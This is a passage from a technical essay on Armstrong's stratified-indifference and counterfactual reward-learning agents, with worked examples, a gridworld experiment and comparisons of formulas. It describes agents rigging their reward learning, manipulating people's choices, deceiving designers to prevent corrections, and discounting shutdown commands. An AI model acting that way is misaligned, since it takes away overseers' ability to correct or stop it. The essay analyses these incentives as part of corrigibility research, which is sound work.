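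Suppose the agent does nothing to affect the choice. When people choose $u$, the average value of $u$ is 0.1. When they choose $v$, the average value of $v$ is $0.1\cdot1+0.9\cdot0.5=0.55$. Each case has probability 0.5, so they contribute $0.5\cdot0.1=0.05$ and $0.5\cdot0.55=0.275$, for a total of 0.325. Armstrong's post has 0.525 instead of 0.275, an error that a commenter corrected. The 0.525 is the average of $v$ over all worlds, including those where people choose $u$, so $v$ doesn't count.

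An ordinary agent would force people to choose $v$ and expect 0.55. A designer might try to remove this incentive by paying the agent compensation, in one of two ways:

- If people choose $v$, the compensation makes the agent's reward equal to what it would expect if they had chosen $u$.
- If the agent changes the probability that people choose $u$, the compensation gives it the reward it would expect if that probability were still 0.5.

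The agent can exploit either rule by making people choose $u$ if and only if the ticket wins. The agent then has the prize money whenever people choose $u$, so $u$ is worth 1. The first rule raises the reward for $v$ to 1 as well, so the agent expects 1. Under the second rule it expects $0.5\cdot1+0.5\cdot0.5=0.75$. The ticket still wins only one time in ten, but the agent gets credit as if the ticket won much more often. Armstrong calls such a scheme an infinite improbability drive.

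The second rule fails because it uses only the net change in probability. If the ticket loses, the trick changes people's choice from $u$ to $v$, which affects worlds with a total probability of $0.9\cdot0.5=0.45$. If the ticket wins, it changes their choice from $v$ to $u$, which affects $0.1\cdot0.5=0.05$. The net change is a shift of 0.4 from $u$ to $v$. The rule compensates the agent as if $u$ were worth 1 across that 0.4, although people stopped choosing $u$ only in worlds where the ticket lost and $u$ is worth 0.

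The stratified agent judges every world by the choice that people would have made in it. The lottery result doesn't depend on the agent's action, and under the default it doesn't depend on people's choice either, so the ticket wins with probability 0.1 in both groups of worlds. Where people would have chosen $u$, the trick still gives $u$ an average of 0.1. Where they would have chosen $v$, a winning ticket now makes them choose $u$. The agent then spends the money on $u$, and $v$ stays at 0.5. Hence

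$$E_s(a)=0.5\cdot0.1+0.5\cdot0.5=0.3.$$

This is 0.025 less than the agent gets by doing nothing. The whole loss comes from the worlds where the ticket wins and people would have chosen $v$. These worlds have probability 0.05, and $v$ is 0.5 lower in them than it would have been. Forcing people to choose $v$ in every case is worse still, at $0.5\cdot0+0.5\cdot0.55=0.275$.

| How the agent scores its actions | Do nothing | Force $u$ exactly when the ticket wins |
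|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.325 | 0.55 |
| Reward for $v$ set equal to reward for $u$ | 0.1 | 1 |
| Compensation for the change in probability | 0.325 | 0.75 |
| Stratified expected utility | 0.325 | 0.3 |

After the trick, people choose $u$ with probability 0.1, $u$ is worth 1 when they choose it, and $v$ is worth 0.5 when they choose $v$. The stratified agent avoids the trick, but it would take a different action that fits the same description. Suppose this action sets $u$ to 1 and $v$ to 0.5 in every world, and the probability that people choose $u$ happens to fall to 0.1 at the same time. Its stratified expected utility is $0.5\cdot1+0.5\cdot0.5=0.75$, so the agent takes it. This is reasonable, because $u$ is 1 even in the worlds where people no longer choose it.

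### What the agent must know about causes

Armstrong's first version had no causal graph. It sorted worlds by the values that $u$ and $v$ would take under the default, then followed how probability "flows" from those values to new ones under another action. This also gives 0.325 and 0.3 for the lottery. Three days later, in *The non indifferent behaviour of stratified indifference*, Armstrong described a case where the flow was not well defined.

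Two events, $X$ and $Y$, each have probability 1/2. People choose the utility $u$ if $X$ happens and the utility $v$ if it doesn't. If $Y$ happens, $u$ is 0 and $v$ is 1, and if it doesn't, $u$ is 1 and $v$ is 0. By default, both events happen or neither does, so people always choose the utility that is 0. The agent can instead make exactly one of them happen, and then people always choose the utility that is 1.

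Whether this counts as manipulation depends on which event the agent changes. If $X$ is already settled and the agent changes $Y$, people choose as they would have anyway, and the agent makes the utility they choose equal 1, so the action scores 1. If $Y$ is already settled and the agent changes $X$, it switches people to whichever utility was already 1, and the action scores 0. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the agent needs to know what causes what to tell them apart.

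Armstrong considered only the case where $X$ comes first. He found the agent's action sensible, since it amounts to waiting until people's choice is clear and then maximising the utility they chose. But he thought it didn't quite fit the idea of indifference, because a merely indifferent agent would have no reason to find out what people want.

A causal graph may still leave a counterfactual question open if a node's value depends partly on chance. *Causal graphs and counterfactuals* gives an example in which $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1, an arrow runs from $A$ to $B$, and $B$ equals $A$ with probability 75%. Even if we know that $B$ would be 0 if $A$ were 0, the graph doesn't determine what $B$ would be if $A$ were 1.

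If $B$ copies $A$ with probability 0.75 and reverses it with probability 0.25, then $B$ must be copying here, so it would certainly be 1. Suppose instead that $B$ copies $A$ with probability 0.5, is always 1 with probability 0.25, and is always 0 with probability 0.25. Then $B$ is either copying $A$ or always 0, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so it would be 1 with probability 2/3. Both mechanisms have the same graph and the same 75% correlation.

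A stratified agent faces this kind of question whenever it infers something from what would happen under the default and then asks what would happen under its action. The solution, which a commenter attributes to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is to make every node a deterministic function of its causes and put all randomness in exogenous variables, which nothing else in the model causes. The first mechanism then has an exogenous variable $Y$ that is 1 with probability 0.75, and $B$ copies $A$ if $Y=1$ and reverses it if $Y=0$. Because $A$ does not affect $Y$, the agent can keep what it has learned about $Y$ when it switches from the default to its real action.

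The formula also depends on a particular default. A commenter on *Simplified explanation of stratification* suggested a simpler rule that sorts worlds directly by the present entry $W_0$. This works for the paper, but the agent can identify $W_0$ as the relevant variable only because it determines the final entry under the default. Under a different action, some other variable might determine it.

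The commenter also suggested a rule that does use the default, and scores a strategy $s$ by

$$P(W_1=u\mid\varnothing)\,E(u\mid W_1=u,s)+P(W_1=v\mid\varnothing)\,E(v\mid W_1=v,s).$$

Taken literally, this brings back the lottery trick. If people choose $u$ under the trick, the ticket must have won, so the score is again $0.5\cdot1+0.5\cdot0.5=0.75$. The agent must work out what people's choice implies about the world while the action is still set to the default. If it waits until it has switched to its real strategy, the choice may already result from that strategy.

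### People who change their minds

Suppose people have written $u$ on the paper but decide within the hour to replace it with $v$. If they would have done so whatever the agent did, the stratified agent follows $v$, because the cause of their decision is not a descendant of $A$ and the change would also have happened under the default.

If people instead switch to $v$ because they see the agent behaving badly, the entry stays $u$, because under the default the agent does nothing and nobody sees any bad behaviour. The agent therefore keeps judging its actions by $u$ while people are trying to correct it. *Simplified explanation of stratification* discusses adding a node for people's basic personalities, which the agent doesn't affect. The agent could then learn about those personalities, but it would still consider only what they would have led to under the default.

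This is a serious weakness in a method that Armstrong proposed for corrigibility. Let $u$ be a useful task and $v$ be shutting down. In the comments on Armstrong's second post, a reader pointed out that people would probably not shut down an agent that did nothing. Then $P(I_v=1\mid\varnothing)$ is close to 0, and the agent judges its actions almost entirely by $u$. The reader also considered that some people might be impatient enough to shut down even an idle agent. The agent would then try to find out whether its own users are impatient, and would treat a shutdown command only as evidence about this, sometimes ignoring the command. Armstrong agreed with this description.

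The causal graph alone can't support an exception for cases where people learn something from what the agent does, because it doesn't distinguish learning from manipulation. Whether the agent shows people a real flaw in their plans or lies to them about one, the arrows run from its action to their beliefs and from their beliefs to what they write. Armstrong thinks telling learning and manipulation apart may be fundamentally hard.

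A commenter on the simplified explanation proposed a test that uses people's beliefs as well as the graph. Suppose that people are uncertain about their own utility function, and that without interference their beliefs would gradually converge on some function $u^*$. An action $a$ then helps them learn by time $t$ if it makes them more confident in $u^*$ than they would have been had the agent done nothing:

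$$P^H_t(u^*\mid a)>P^H_t(u^*\mid\varnothing),$$

where $P^H_t$ stands for the people's own probabilities at time $t$. This test can tell whether the agent speeds up their learning. After talking to Armstrong, the commenter realised that he had a harder case in mind, where the agent's actions change what people's beliefs converge on, and change it for the better. The commenter wasn't sure that this would be desirable. The test also ignores influence on $u^*$ from anyone other than the agent, and the probabilities in it are undefined if people no longer exist at time $t$.

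## How does the counterfactual agent learn its reward?

A counterfactual agent treats as correct the reward function it would have learned by following a default policy, so its actual actions don't affect which function is correct. The stratified agent pursues a similar aim with a causal graph. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable agents*, Armstrong said that his work on counterfactual learning would replace the stratified version. The counterfactual agent needs only a prior over environments, a learning process and a default policy. Armstrong and colleagues use this design to turn any learning process, however riggable, into an uninfluenceable one.

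### The construction

Let $\rho$ be the original learning process and $\pi_0$ the default policy. For each possible environment $\mu$, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It works out which complete histories $\pi_0$ would produce in $\mu$, and how likely each one is.
2. It applies $\rho$ to each of these imagined histories, which gives probabilities for the reward functions.
3. It averages those probabilities, giving each history a weight equal to its probability.

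In symbols, with $h'_n$ for an imagined history,

$$P(R\mid\eta_{\pi_0},\mu)=\sum_{h'_n}P(h'_n\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h'_n,\rho).$$

The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. It therefore averages a second time, over the environments that remain possible after its real history $h_n$:

$$P(R\mid h_n,\rho_{\pi_0})=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta_{\pi_0},\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi).$$

The new process $\rho_{\pi_0}$ is uninfluenceable because the rule $\eta_{\pi_0}$ gives each reward function a probability in each environment, as the definition requires. This rule does not depend on the agent's real policy, so real actions affect only the evidence that the agent gathers about $\mu$.

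*Learning and manipulating learning* gives an example with two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI has to find out whether people want cake or death. In the original learning process, the AI works out which guard is truthful, asks him, and takes his answer as final. Suppose the AI is fairly sure which guard is truthful and expects him to say "cake", but death would be easier to maximise. The AI then gains by never asking, or by taking control of the guard and forcing him to say "death". In the counterfactual version, the correct answer is the one the truthful guard would have given if the AI had asked him immediately. Forcing him to say something else later doesn't change that answer, and not asking doesn't make an AI that expects "cake" any less sure of it.

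### The child whose default is to ask its mother

In the example of the child choosing a career, let the default policy be to ask the mother. Then $\eta_{\pi_0}$ assigns the banker reward $R_B$ to $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$, where she would say "banker", and the doctor reward $R_D$ to $\mu_{DB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$.

If the child knows that it is in $\mu_{BD}$, it knows from the start that its reward function is $R_B$. It may still ask its father and hear "doctor", but the answer doesn't change its reward function. In the version where asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the original child asks her anyway and gets 9, while the counterfactual child asks its father and gets 10.

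If all four environments are equally likely, the father's answer is worthless as evidence. After the father says "banker", the child can rule out $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DD}$, so

$$P(R_B\mid FB,\rho_{\pi_0})=\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0=\tfrac12.$$

If the parents are certain to agree, the father's answer reveals the mother's, and the child can learn equally well from either. In that case $\rho_{\pi_0}$ is the same as the original process.

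The original process could become riggable when the child found new information, such as a diary suggesting that its mother would say "banker" with probability 3/4. The counterfactual child changes its expected reward function to $\tfrac34R_B+\tfrac14R_D$, and this average stays the same whichever parent it then asks. The construction gives an uninfluenceable process for every prior.

However, the prior now determines what the child can infer from each answer. The father's answer fully determines the reward if the parents always agree and gives no information about it if they answer independently, but a child that can ask only one question can't tell which is true. The counterfactual child therefore needs correct beliefs about answers it will never hear, and it can't check those beliefs from its own experience.

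### Chance inside an environment

What the agent can learn also depends on how the designer models chance. Suppose there is only one possible environment, in which the mother answers "banker" or "doctor" at random with equal probability. The default policy leads to each answer half the time, so $\eta_{\pi_0}$ gives each reward function probability 1/2. The child already knows which environment it is in, so no observation can change those probabilities. Even if it follows the default policy and hears its mother say "banker", it still gives $R_D$ probability 1/2.

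The designer can avoid this by replacing the random environment with two deterministic ones, each with probability 1/2. In one the mother would say "banker", and in the other she would say "doctor". Every history has the same probability as before, but now the child can infer from the mother's answer which environment it is in, and so which reward function is correct. The stratified agent needed the same fix when nodes in its causal graph depended on chance.

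A random default policy also leaves the agent with a mixture of reward functions. If the default is to toss a coin and ask the mother on heads and the father on tails, the child in $\mu_{BD}$ gives each reward function probability 1/2 even when it knows both parents' answers. The designer may want this, since it gives both parents equal weight.

### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The board has four columns and three rows:

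| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | | money | | |
| **Middle row** | father | start | | mother |
| **Bottom row** | | stethoscope | | |

The agent can move north, south, east or west. It gets a reward of 10 under $R_B$ for entering the square with the money, and a reward of 1 under $R_D$ for entering the square with the stethoscope. It loses 0.1 each turn under both reward functions. An episode ends when the agent enters either of those squares or walks into a wall.

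The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square. The standard agent accepts the first answer it gets, and if it never asks, it gives each reward function probability 1/2. The counterfactual agent's default policy, "east, east, east", would take it to the mother and then into the wall, so its correct reward function is whichever one the mother would name.

Under the first of four priors, $\xi_{BD}$, the agent is certain that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Under $\xi_{DD}$, it is certain that both would say "doctor". Under $\xi_2$, all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Under $\xi_1$, the parents would give the same answer, which is equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor".

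Both agents learned by Q-learning. Each of the 36 states combines one of the 12 squares with one of three beliefs (certain of $R_B$, certain of $R_D$, or evenly split). The exploration rate was 0.1, and episodes lasted at most ten steps. The learning rate for the $n$th update of an action's estimate in a given state was $1/n$. Armstrong and colleagues ran each set-up 1000 times and plotted the average estimated value of the resulting policies.

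The table gives the value of the best policy for each agent. The "nominal" value is the standard agent's own estimate, and the "true" value is what it would earn under the reward function the mother would name.

| Prior | What the standard agent does | Nominal value | True value | What the counterfactual agent does | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\xi_{BD}$ | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | takes the money at once | 9.9 |
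| $\xi_{DD}$ | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| $\xi_2$ | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | asks the mother and follows her answer | 5.0 |
| $\xi_1$ | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 |

Under $\xi_{BD}$ the standard agent is certain what the mother would say, but its learning process only counts answers it has actually received. If it went straight to the money, it would remain evenly split between the reward functions and would value the money at only $\tfrac12\cdot10-0.1=4.9$. So it walks to the mother to ask her and then walks back, which takes five turns. Going directly would earn 0.4 more under both reward functions, so the detour sacrifices reward with certainty.

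A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* found it strange that an agent could know in advance how each of its actions would change its reward function. The counterfactual agent avoids this problem because it immediately uses whatever it knows about the mother's answer.

**Refusing to ask.** Under $\xi_{DD}$ the standard agent knows that either parent would say "doctor". Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope would earn only $1-0.3=0.7$. If the agent asks nobody, it still gives $R_B$ probability 1/2, so it takes the money for a nominal 4.9. By the mother's standard, the money is worth nothing and the agent has only used up a turn. The earlier child could not do this, because it had to ask one of the parents. In the gridworld, the process is riggable under this prior because the agent can choose not to ask.

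**Asking the wrong person.** Under $\xi_2$ the father is closer than the mother, so the standard agent saves two turns by asking him. It expects $\tfrac12\cdot9.7+\tfrac12\cdot0.7=5.2$. But half the time the mother would have disagreed, and then the agent fetches the wrong object and gets −0.3. Its true value is therefore

$$\tfrac12\cdot5.2+\tfrac12\cdot(-0.3)=2.45.$$

By the mother's standard, the agent would do better to ignore both parents and take the money, which is worth 4.9 on average. The counterfactual agent asks the mother, which is worth 5.0, only 0.1 more than taking the money without asking. Armstrong and colleagues report that both agents learned slowly under this prior. If the penalty per turn were more than 0.125, the counterfactual agent would not ask, because the penalty for the walk would exceed the value of the answer.

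Under $\xi_1$ both agents ask the father. The counterfactual agent does so even though its default policy is to ask the mother, because it can infer her answer from his. The default policy determines which reward function is correct, but the agent can learn about that function in other ways.

### Who decides which reward is true?

Armstrong and colleagues treat the counterfactual process as correct and judge both agents by it. The counterfactual agent maximises this measure, so once it has learned its best policy, no other agent with the same prior can score higher. The comparison shows how much the standard agent loses when judged by the counterfactual process, but it can't show that the designer was right to choose that process.

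The gridworld is simple enough that we can work out what would happen under other defaults. In the next table, each pair gives the true value for the standard agent, then for the counterfactual agent. Armstrong and colleagues tested only the first row.

| Default policy | $\xi_{BD}$ | $\xi_{DD}$ | $\xi_2$ | $\xi_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9.5 / 9.9 | −0.1 / 0.9 | 2.45 / 5.0 | 5.2 / 5.2 |
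| Ask the father | −0.5 / 0.9 | −0.1 / 0.9 | 5.2 / 5.2 | 5.2 / 5.2 |
| Ask nobody | 4.5 / 4.9 | 4.9 / 4.9 | 2.45 / 4.9 | 2.45 / 4.9 |

If the father is the right person to ask, the standard agent makes no mistake under $\xi_2$. Its loss in the experiment comes from the designer's choice to trust the parent who is further away. If the default is to ask nobody, the correct reward function weights $R_B$ and $R_D$ equally in every environment, and not asking under $\xi_{DD}$, as the standard agent does, is optimal.

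Whatever the default, walking to the mother before taking the money is worse under $\xi_{BD}$ than taking it directly, for $R_B$, $R_D$ and every blend of the two. The fault here is in the standard learning process.

The experiment is also small enough to calculate every value by hand, and the designers gave the agents the correct prior and the correct rule for updating their beliefs. In a less artificial setting, an agent would have to work out for itself what people would have said under the default. Armstrong and colleagues suggest trying learning methods on common benchmark problems next.

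### Doing nothing, never being switched on, or only learning

Doing nothing is the simplest default. It works in the example where the reward is written on paper, because people will write something whether or not the agent acts. But if the parents only answer when asked, the agent would never learn anything about its reward function, though its learning process would be uninfluenceable, as in the bottom row of the last table. A commenter on *Simplified explanation of stratification* noted that this default assumes an inactive agent would still observe something connected with the true utility function.

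People may also conclude that an agent that does nothing is broken, try to repair it, and write down a different reward function because of what they think went wrong. The agent would then have to predict the outcome of a repair that nobody needs to carry out. Another commenter asked what practical problems would arise if the default were to produce no output. One reply described the default as "turn yourself off and do nothing", which might look less like a fault but could still prompt people to switch the agent back on.

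If the default is that nobody ever switched the agent on, people have no silent machine to react to. Armstrong suggested this default in the same post for another reason. An agent's program determines what it does, so an agent that understands its own program may have to suppose something logically impossible to imagine acting differently. It can more easily suppose that some outside event stopped people from switching it on.

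However, this default doesn't fit the formula as it stands. The learning process $\rho$ assigns probabilities to reward functions after complete histories of actions and observations, and an agent that never ran has no history. The designer would have to define the reward function through some other fact, such as what the paper would have said. The agent also has to predict a world that may diverge further from the real one over time. It can guess fairly easily what people would have written within an hour, but after a capable agent has spent ten years changing the world, there may be very little evidence left of what they would have written without it.

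As with the stratified agent, the default can also be a policy that only learns what people want. Such a policy can ask questions that an inactive agent would not, and "go to the mother" is a very simple version of it. Because the policy aims only to learn, whatever the answer turns out to be, it has no incentive to push people towards a reward that is easy to earn. It could still influence them by accident, for instance through the order of its questions. And if the designer measures learning by how confident the policy becomes, the policy may do best by pressing people for quick and simple answers.

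How much the choice of counterfactual matters may depend on what the agent is learning. In the discussion of *Uninfluenceable agents*, a commenter distinguished narrow values, such as whether someone is having a nice time now, from ambitious values about how the universe should be in the long run. Armstrong replied that narrow learning gives the same result in many counterfactual situations, while ambitious learning depends much more on the details of the counterfactual. For example, an agent learning whether its owner likes coffee should get the same answer under any sensible default, but one learning how its owner would like civilisation to develop may get different answers under a default of silence and a default of long conversations.

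### Defaults that would do harm

A policy that aims only to learn could be dangerous if an agent carried it out. Armstrong considers a default policy of taking people apart to see what they prefer, and argues that the agent need not follow it. If this process would reveal that people strongly prefer not to be taken apart, the agent will leave them intact and try to deduce what the process would have found.

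This reply depends on the harmful default giving the right answer. Suppose the child's default is to threaten its mother until she says "banker". If she would give in to the threat in every environment, $\eta_{\pi_0}$ assigns $R_B$ to every environment. The real child threatens nobody, but it becomes a banker because of what its mother would have said under threat. The child can do nothing to change this result, so its learning process is uninfluenceable, even though the designer has built manipulation into the default.

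A designer could do this without noticing, by using an existing riggable agent's behaviour as the default policy. In $\mu_{BD}$ such an agent asks the mother because banking gives it more reward. The counterfactual agent would then take $R_B$ as its correct reward function, even though the existing agent chose whom to ask because of the incentive that the construction was supposed to remove. Uninfluenceability only prevents the agent from changing the outcome of the default policy, so the designer needs some other reason to trust that outcome.

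### A shutdown button that nobody would have pressed

People would probably not shut down an idle machine. A reader raised this objection to the stratified agent in the comments on *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, and it applies equally to a counterfactual agent whose default is to do nothing. Let $R_S$ be the reward function for shutting down, which the original process $\rho$ selects when people press a button. If nobody would press the button on an idle agent in any possible environment, then $P(R_S\mid\eta_{\pi_0},\mu)=0$ for every $\mu$. The agent's probability for $R_S$ is an average of these zeros, so it stays at 0 after every history, and pressing the button never changes the agent's goal.

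Suppose instead that 10% of people are impatient enough to shut down even an idle agent. The agent then starts with a probability of 0.1 for $R_S$. Now it does something alarming, which makes every impatient person press the button, and 90% of patient people too. When someone presses it, the agent's probability that this person is impatient becomes

$$\frac{0.1\cdot1}{0.1\cdot1+0.9\cdot0.9}\approx0.11.$$

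The agent has learned almost nothing from being shut down, because nearly everyone would have pressed the shutdown button after what it did. The more obviously bad its behaviour is, the less it can learn from a shutdown command about how people would have treated an idle machine.

A different default can help, such as one in which the agent explains its plans to people and waits for their verdict. Suppose the correct reward function is $R_S$ if they would reject the plans. A real press of the button is then evidence about what their verdict would have been. If people are equally likely to accept or reject the plans, and they press the button in 90% of the cases where they would have rejected them and 10% of the cases where they would have accepted them, a press raises the probability of $R_S$ from 0.5 to 0.9.

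But pressing the button has much less effect if the agent is already almost certain that people would have accepted its plans. If the agent initially gives $R_S$ a probability of 0.001, the same press raises it to only about 0.009. This is reasonable if the agent has predicted people's verdict correctly, but if it has misunderstood them, it will ignore the signal that was meant to stop it.

Like the stratified agent, the counterfactual agent has no motive to keep the button working. It values the button only as a source of evidence, and it may have better sources. Designers who want a reliable off switch therefore need something other than the agent's reward to keep it working.

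### Correcting the process while the agent runs

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. In the gridworld, for example, suppose the agent knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that the designers can still change the rule from "the mother's answer counts" to "the father's answer counts". The agent can earn 9.9 under the first rule and 0.9 under the second, so it gains 9 if it can talk the designers out of the change or hide whatever would have prompted it.

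The counterfactual construction can be applied to this larger process too. The correct rule is then the one the designers would have settled on under the default policy, so the agent gains nothing by deceiving them. Changes they would have made anyway still count, but those caused by the agent's actual actions are only evidence about what the designers would have done under the default.

This gives up much of the benefit of keeping people involved, which was that they could correct the reward function when the agent discovered an exploit. If the default is for the agent to do nothing, it discovers no exploits, so nobody would have made the correction. A default in which the agent explains its plans could recover some of these corrections, but only for exploits that the agent can foresee and describe. If an exploit surprises everyone, including the agent, it may be hard to connect the designers'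 later objection with anything they would have said beforehand.

Armstrong and colleagues accept that designers must therefore specify a great deal rigorously in advance, including what the words in the learning process mean. In the gridworld, asking a parent means entering a certain square. For a robot in a house, the designer would have to specify what counts as a parent and what counts as asking. This is an instance of the *symbol grounding problem*, which is how to connect symbols to the things they stand for. If playing an old recording of the mother counts as asking her, the robot may learn from the wrong source even though it can't influence what that source would have said under the default. Armstrong and colleagues leave this problem open, and ask whether some compromise might be "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to modify while the agent runs.

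## Are the stratified and the counterfactual agent the same?

Armstrong introduced the counterfactual agent in a June 2017 forum post and wrote that it was equivalent to his earlier stratified agents. He argued for this using the example of the reward written on paper, but did not prove it. A counterfactual agent whose default is to do nothing tries to learn what people would have written without its interference, and it uses the paper only as evidence of that. The stratified agent treats the paper in much the same way. The two agents are equivalent if every possible environment is deterministic and the agent's later self keeps the same goal. If either condition fails, they may act differently.

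### Two similar formulas

The two designs look alike on paper. Armstrong described the stratified agent as a kind of counterfactual agent in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*. In *Simplified explanation of stratification*, he wrote its goal as

$$W'=u\,(I_u\mid\varnothing)+v\,(I_v\mid\varnothing),$$

where $(I_u\mid\varnothing)$ is 1 if people would choose $u$ under the default and 0 if they would choose $v$.

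Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give the counterfactual agent a reward of nearly the same form. Let $Y$ be the event that people would choose $u$ if the agent followed its default policy. After a complete history $h_n$, the agent's reward is

$$I_Y(h_n)\,u(h_n)+\bigl(1-I_Y(h_n)\bigr)\,v(h_n).$$

But here $I_Y(h_n)$ can be any number from 0 to 1. It is the agent's estimate of how likely $Y$ is, and the agent calculates it by averaging over the states in which its environment may have started:

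$$I_Y(h_n)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid h_n)\,P(\text{people choose }u\mid\pi_0,s).$$

The stratified agent uses what people would have chosen in each possible world, while the counterfactual agent uses an average over all worlds that share a starting state. The question is whether this averaging changes the value of a policy.

### When every environment is deterministic

In the notation of the earlier sections, where each possible environment $\mu$ takes the place of a starting state, the counterfactual agent gives a policy $\pi$ the value

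$$V_c(\pi)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_R\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta_{\pi_0},\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)\,R(h_n).$$

By Bayes' rule, $P(h_n\mid\pi,\xi)\,P(\mu\mid h_n,\xi)$ equals $P(\mu\mid\xi)\,P(h_n\mid\pi,\mu)$. Let $E(R\mid\pi,\mu)$ be the expected value of $R$ if the agent follows $\pi$ in $\mu$. Then

$$V_c(\pi)=\sum_\mu P(\mu\mid\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid\eta_{\pi_0},\mu)\,E(R\mid\pi,\mu).$$

Suppose that every environment is deterministic, the default policy is too, and the original learning process settles on one reward function after each complete history. The default policy then leads to exactly one reward function in each environment. Let $G_R$ be the group of environments in which it leads to $R$. If we add up the environments group by group, we get

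$$V_c(\pi)=\sum_R\sum_{\mu\in G_R}P(\mu\mid\xi)\,E(R\mid\pi,\mu)=\sum_R P(G_R\mid\xi)\,E(R\mid\pi,G_R).$$

With two reward functions $u$ and $v$, the right-hand side is the stratified formula. $P(G_u\mid\xi)$ is the probability that people choose $u$ under the default, and $E(u\mid\pi,G_u)$ is the expected value of $u$ in the worlds where they would choose it. The only difference is that $\pi$ is a whole policy rather than a single action. A commenter on *Simplified explanation of stratification* recommended rating strategies instead of actions, and this was accepted in a reply.

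The gridworld experiment gives a numerical check. Under the prior $\xi_2$, where the parents answer independently, the policy of asking the father and obeying him has a true value of 2.45 by the mother's standard. Sorting the environments by the mother's answer gives the same value. If she would say "banker", the father agrees half the time, so the policy earns 9.7 or −0.3, an average of 4.7. If she would say "doctor", it earns 0.7 or −0.3, an average of 0.2. The two groups are equally likely, so the overall average is 2.45.

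The default policy and the learning process don't have to be deterministic. Suppose the default is to toss a coin and ask the mother on heads and the father on tails. Each of the two environments in which the parents disagree is then split between the two groups, but the two formulas still agree, because the imagined coin has no effect on the agent's real run. Chance inside the environment is different, because it can affect both the imagined run and the real one.

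### A coin inside the environment

Suppose there is only one possible environment. After its first action, the agent sees a fair coin land, and the coin lands the same way whatever that action was. People choose $u$ on heads and $v$ on tails. The agent can then do a task worth 1 under $u$ and 0 under $v$, do another task worth 0 under $u$ and 1 under $v$, or hedge, which is worth 0.6 under both. Its default is to do nothing.

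The counterfactual agent gives $u$ and $v$ a probability of 1/2 each and can't learn which is correct, like the child in a single environment whose mother answers at random. Even after it sees heads and watches people choose $u$, it values either task at 0.5, so it hedges between them.

The stratified agent has a causal graph in which its actions don't affect the coin. The coin lands heads in the worlds where people would have chosen $u$, and the agent can see how it lands. The agent does the task for $u$ if the coin lands heads and the task for $v$ otherwise, so it always earns 1.

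Splitting the environment in two works here as well, as it did when it let the child learn from its mother's answer. If the coin always lands heads in one environment and always lands tails in the other, and the two environments are equally likely, the counterfactual agent follows the coin too.

| Policy | Counterfactual agent, one environment | Stratified agent | Counterfactual agent, two environments |
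|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Do the task that matches the coin | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In the single environment, the counterfactual agent in effect tosses the coin again when it imagines the default. The stratified agent keeps the coin as it fell. We can write down exactly how much this matters. Let $I_R$ be 1 if the default would have led to $R$, given how chance falls, and 0 otherwise. The counterfactual agent multiplies the average of $I_R$ in each environment by the average of $R(h_n)$, whereas the stratified agent averages their product. The difference between an average product and the product of the averages is called a covariance, so

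$$V_s(\pi)-V_c(\pi)=\sum_\mu P(\mu\mid\xi)\sum_R\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(I_R,\,R(h_n)\mid\pi,\mu\bigr).$$

If the agent follows the coin, the covariance is $\tfrac12-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$ for each of the two reward functions, which gives the difference of 0.5 in the table. If it hedges, its reward doesn't vary with the coin, so the covariance is 0.

The stratified agent avoids the problem because *Simplified explanation of stratification* gives it a causal graph that represents the randomness with exogenous variables. Armstrong and colleagues' definition of an environment does not specify what the random outcomes would have been if the agent had acted differently.

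### The wristband and the human check

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which chance remains inside the environment but a well-chosen default keeps it from doing harm. A robot at the door of a concert venue can give an attendee a wristband that marks them as old enough to drink, refuse them one, or ask for identification. If it decides without asking and gets it wrong, there is a 1% chance that a human will check the attendee, correct the mistake and penalise the robot. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gets a reward of 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one. The robot learns that it can get more reward by giving everyone a wristband.

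In their counterfactual version, the question is whether the attendee would have a wristband if the robot always checked identification. Under that default, the wristband depends only on the attendee's age, which is fixed before the robot acts. The random human check has no effect on the result, so a stratified robot would reach the same answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the counterfactual robot gives wristbands and drinks to exactly those attendees it believes are old enough.

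Suppose the designer instead chooses the default "always give a wristband". The robot gives one to a teenager, and a human checks the teenager's age and removes the wristband. The counterfactual robot now knows that the attendee is too young, and that young attendees keep their wristbands 99% of the time under its default. It therefore values serving the drink at $0.99-0.01=0.98$, and serves it. A stratified robot infers that the human would have made the same check under the default and removed the wristband, so it values serving the drink at −1.

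The remedy is again to move the chance event to the start. Armstrong and O'Rourke do this in a proof about another method by adding to the starting state a hidden variable that determines whether a human will check. With that variable, the counterfactual robot can infer from the check that the teenager would have lost the wristband anyway, and it refuses the drink.

Holding chance events at their actual outcomes isn't always better, however. Suppose the agent knows that people want $u$ but write down the wrong letter one time in ten, and this time they write $v$ without any influence from the agent. The stratified agent pursues $v$. The counterfactual agent still gives $u$ a probability of 0.9 if the slip is a chance event inside a single environment. If the two tasks and the hedge have the same values as before, it does the task for $u$, which is what people want. A designer who wants the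 agent to ignore such slips might prefer to average over them, though it would be clearer to write a learning process that corrects for them.

### Waiting for an answer or picking one at random

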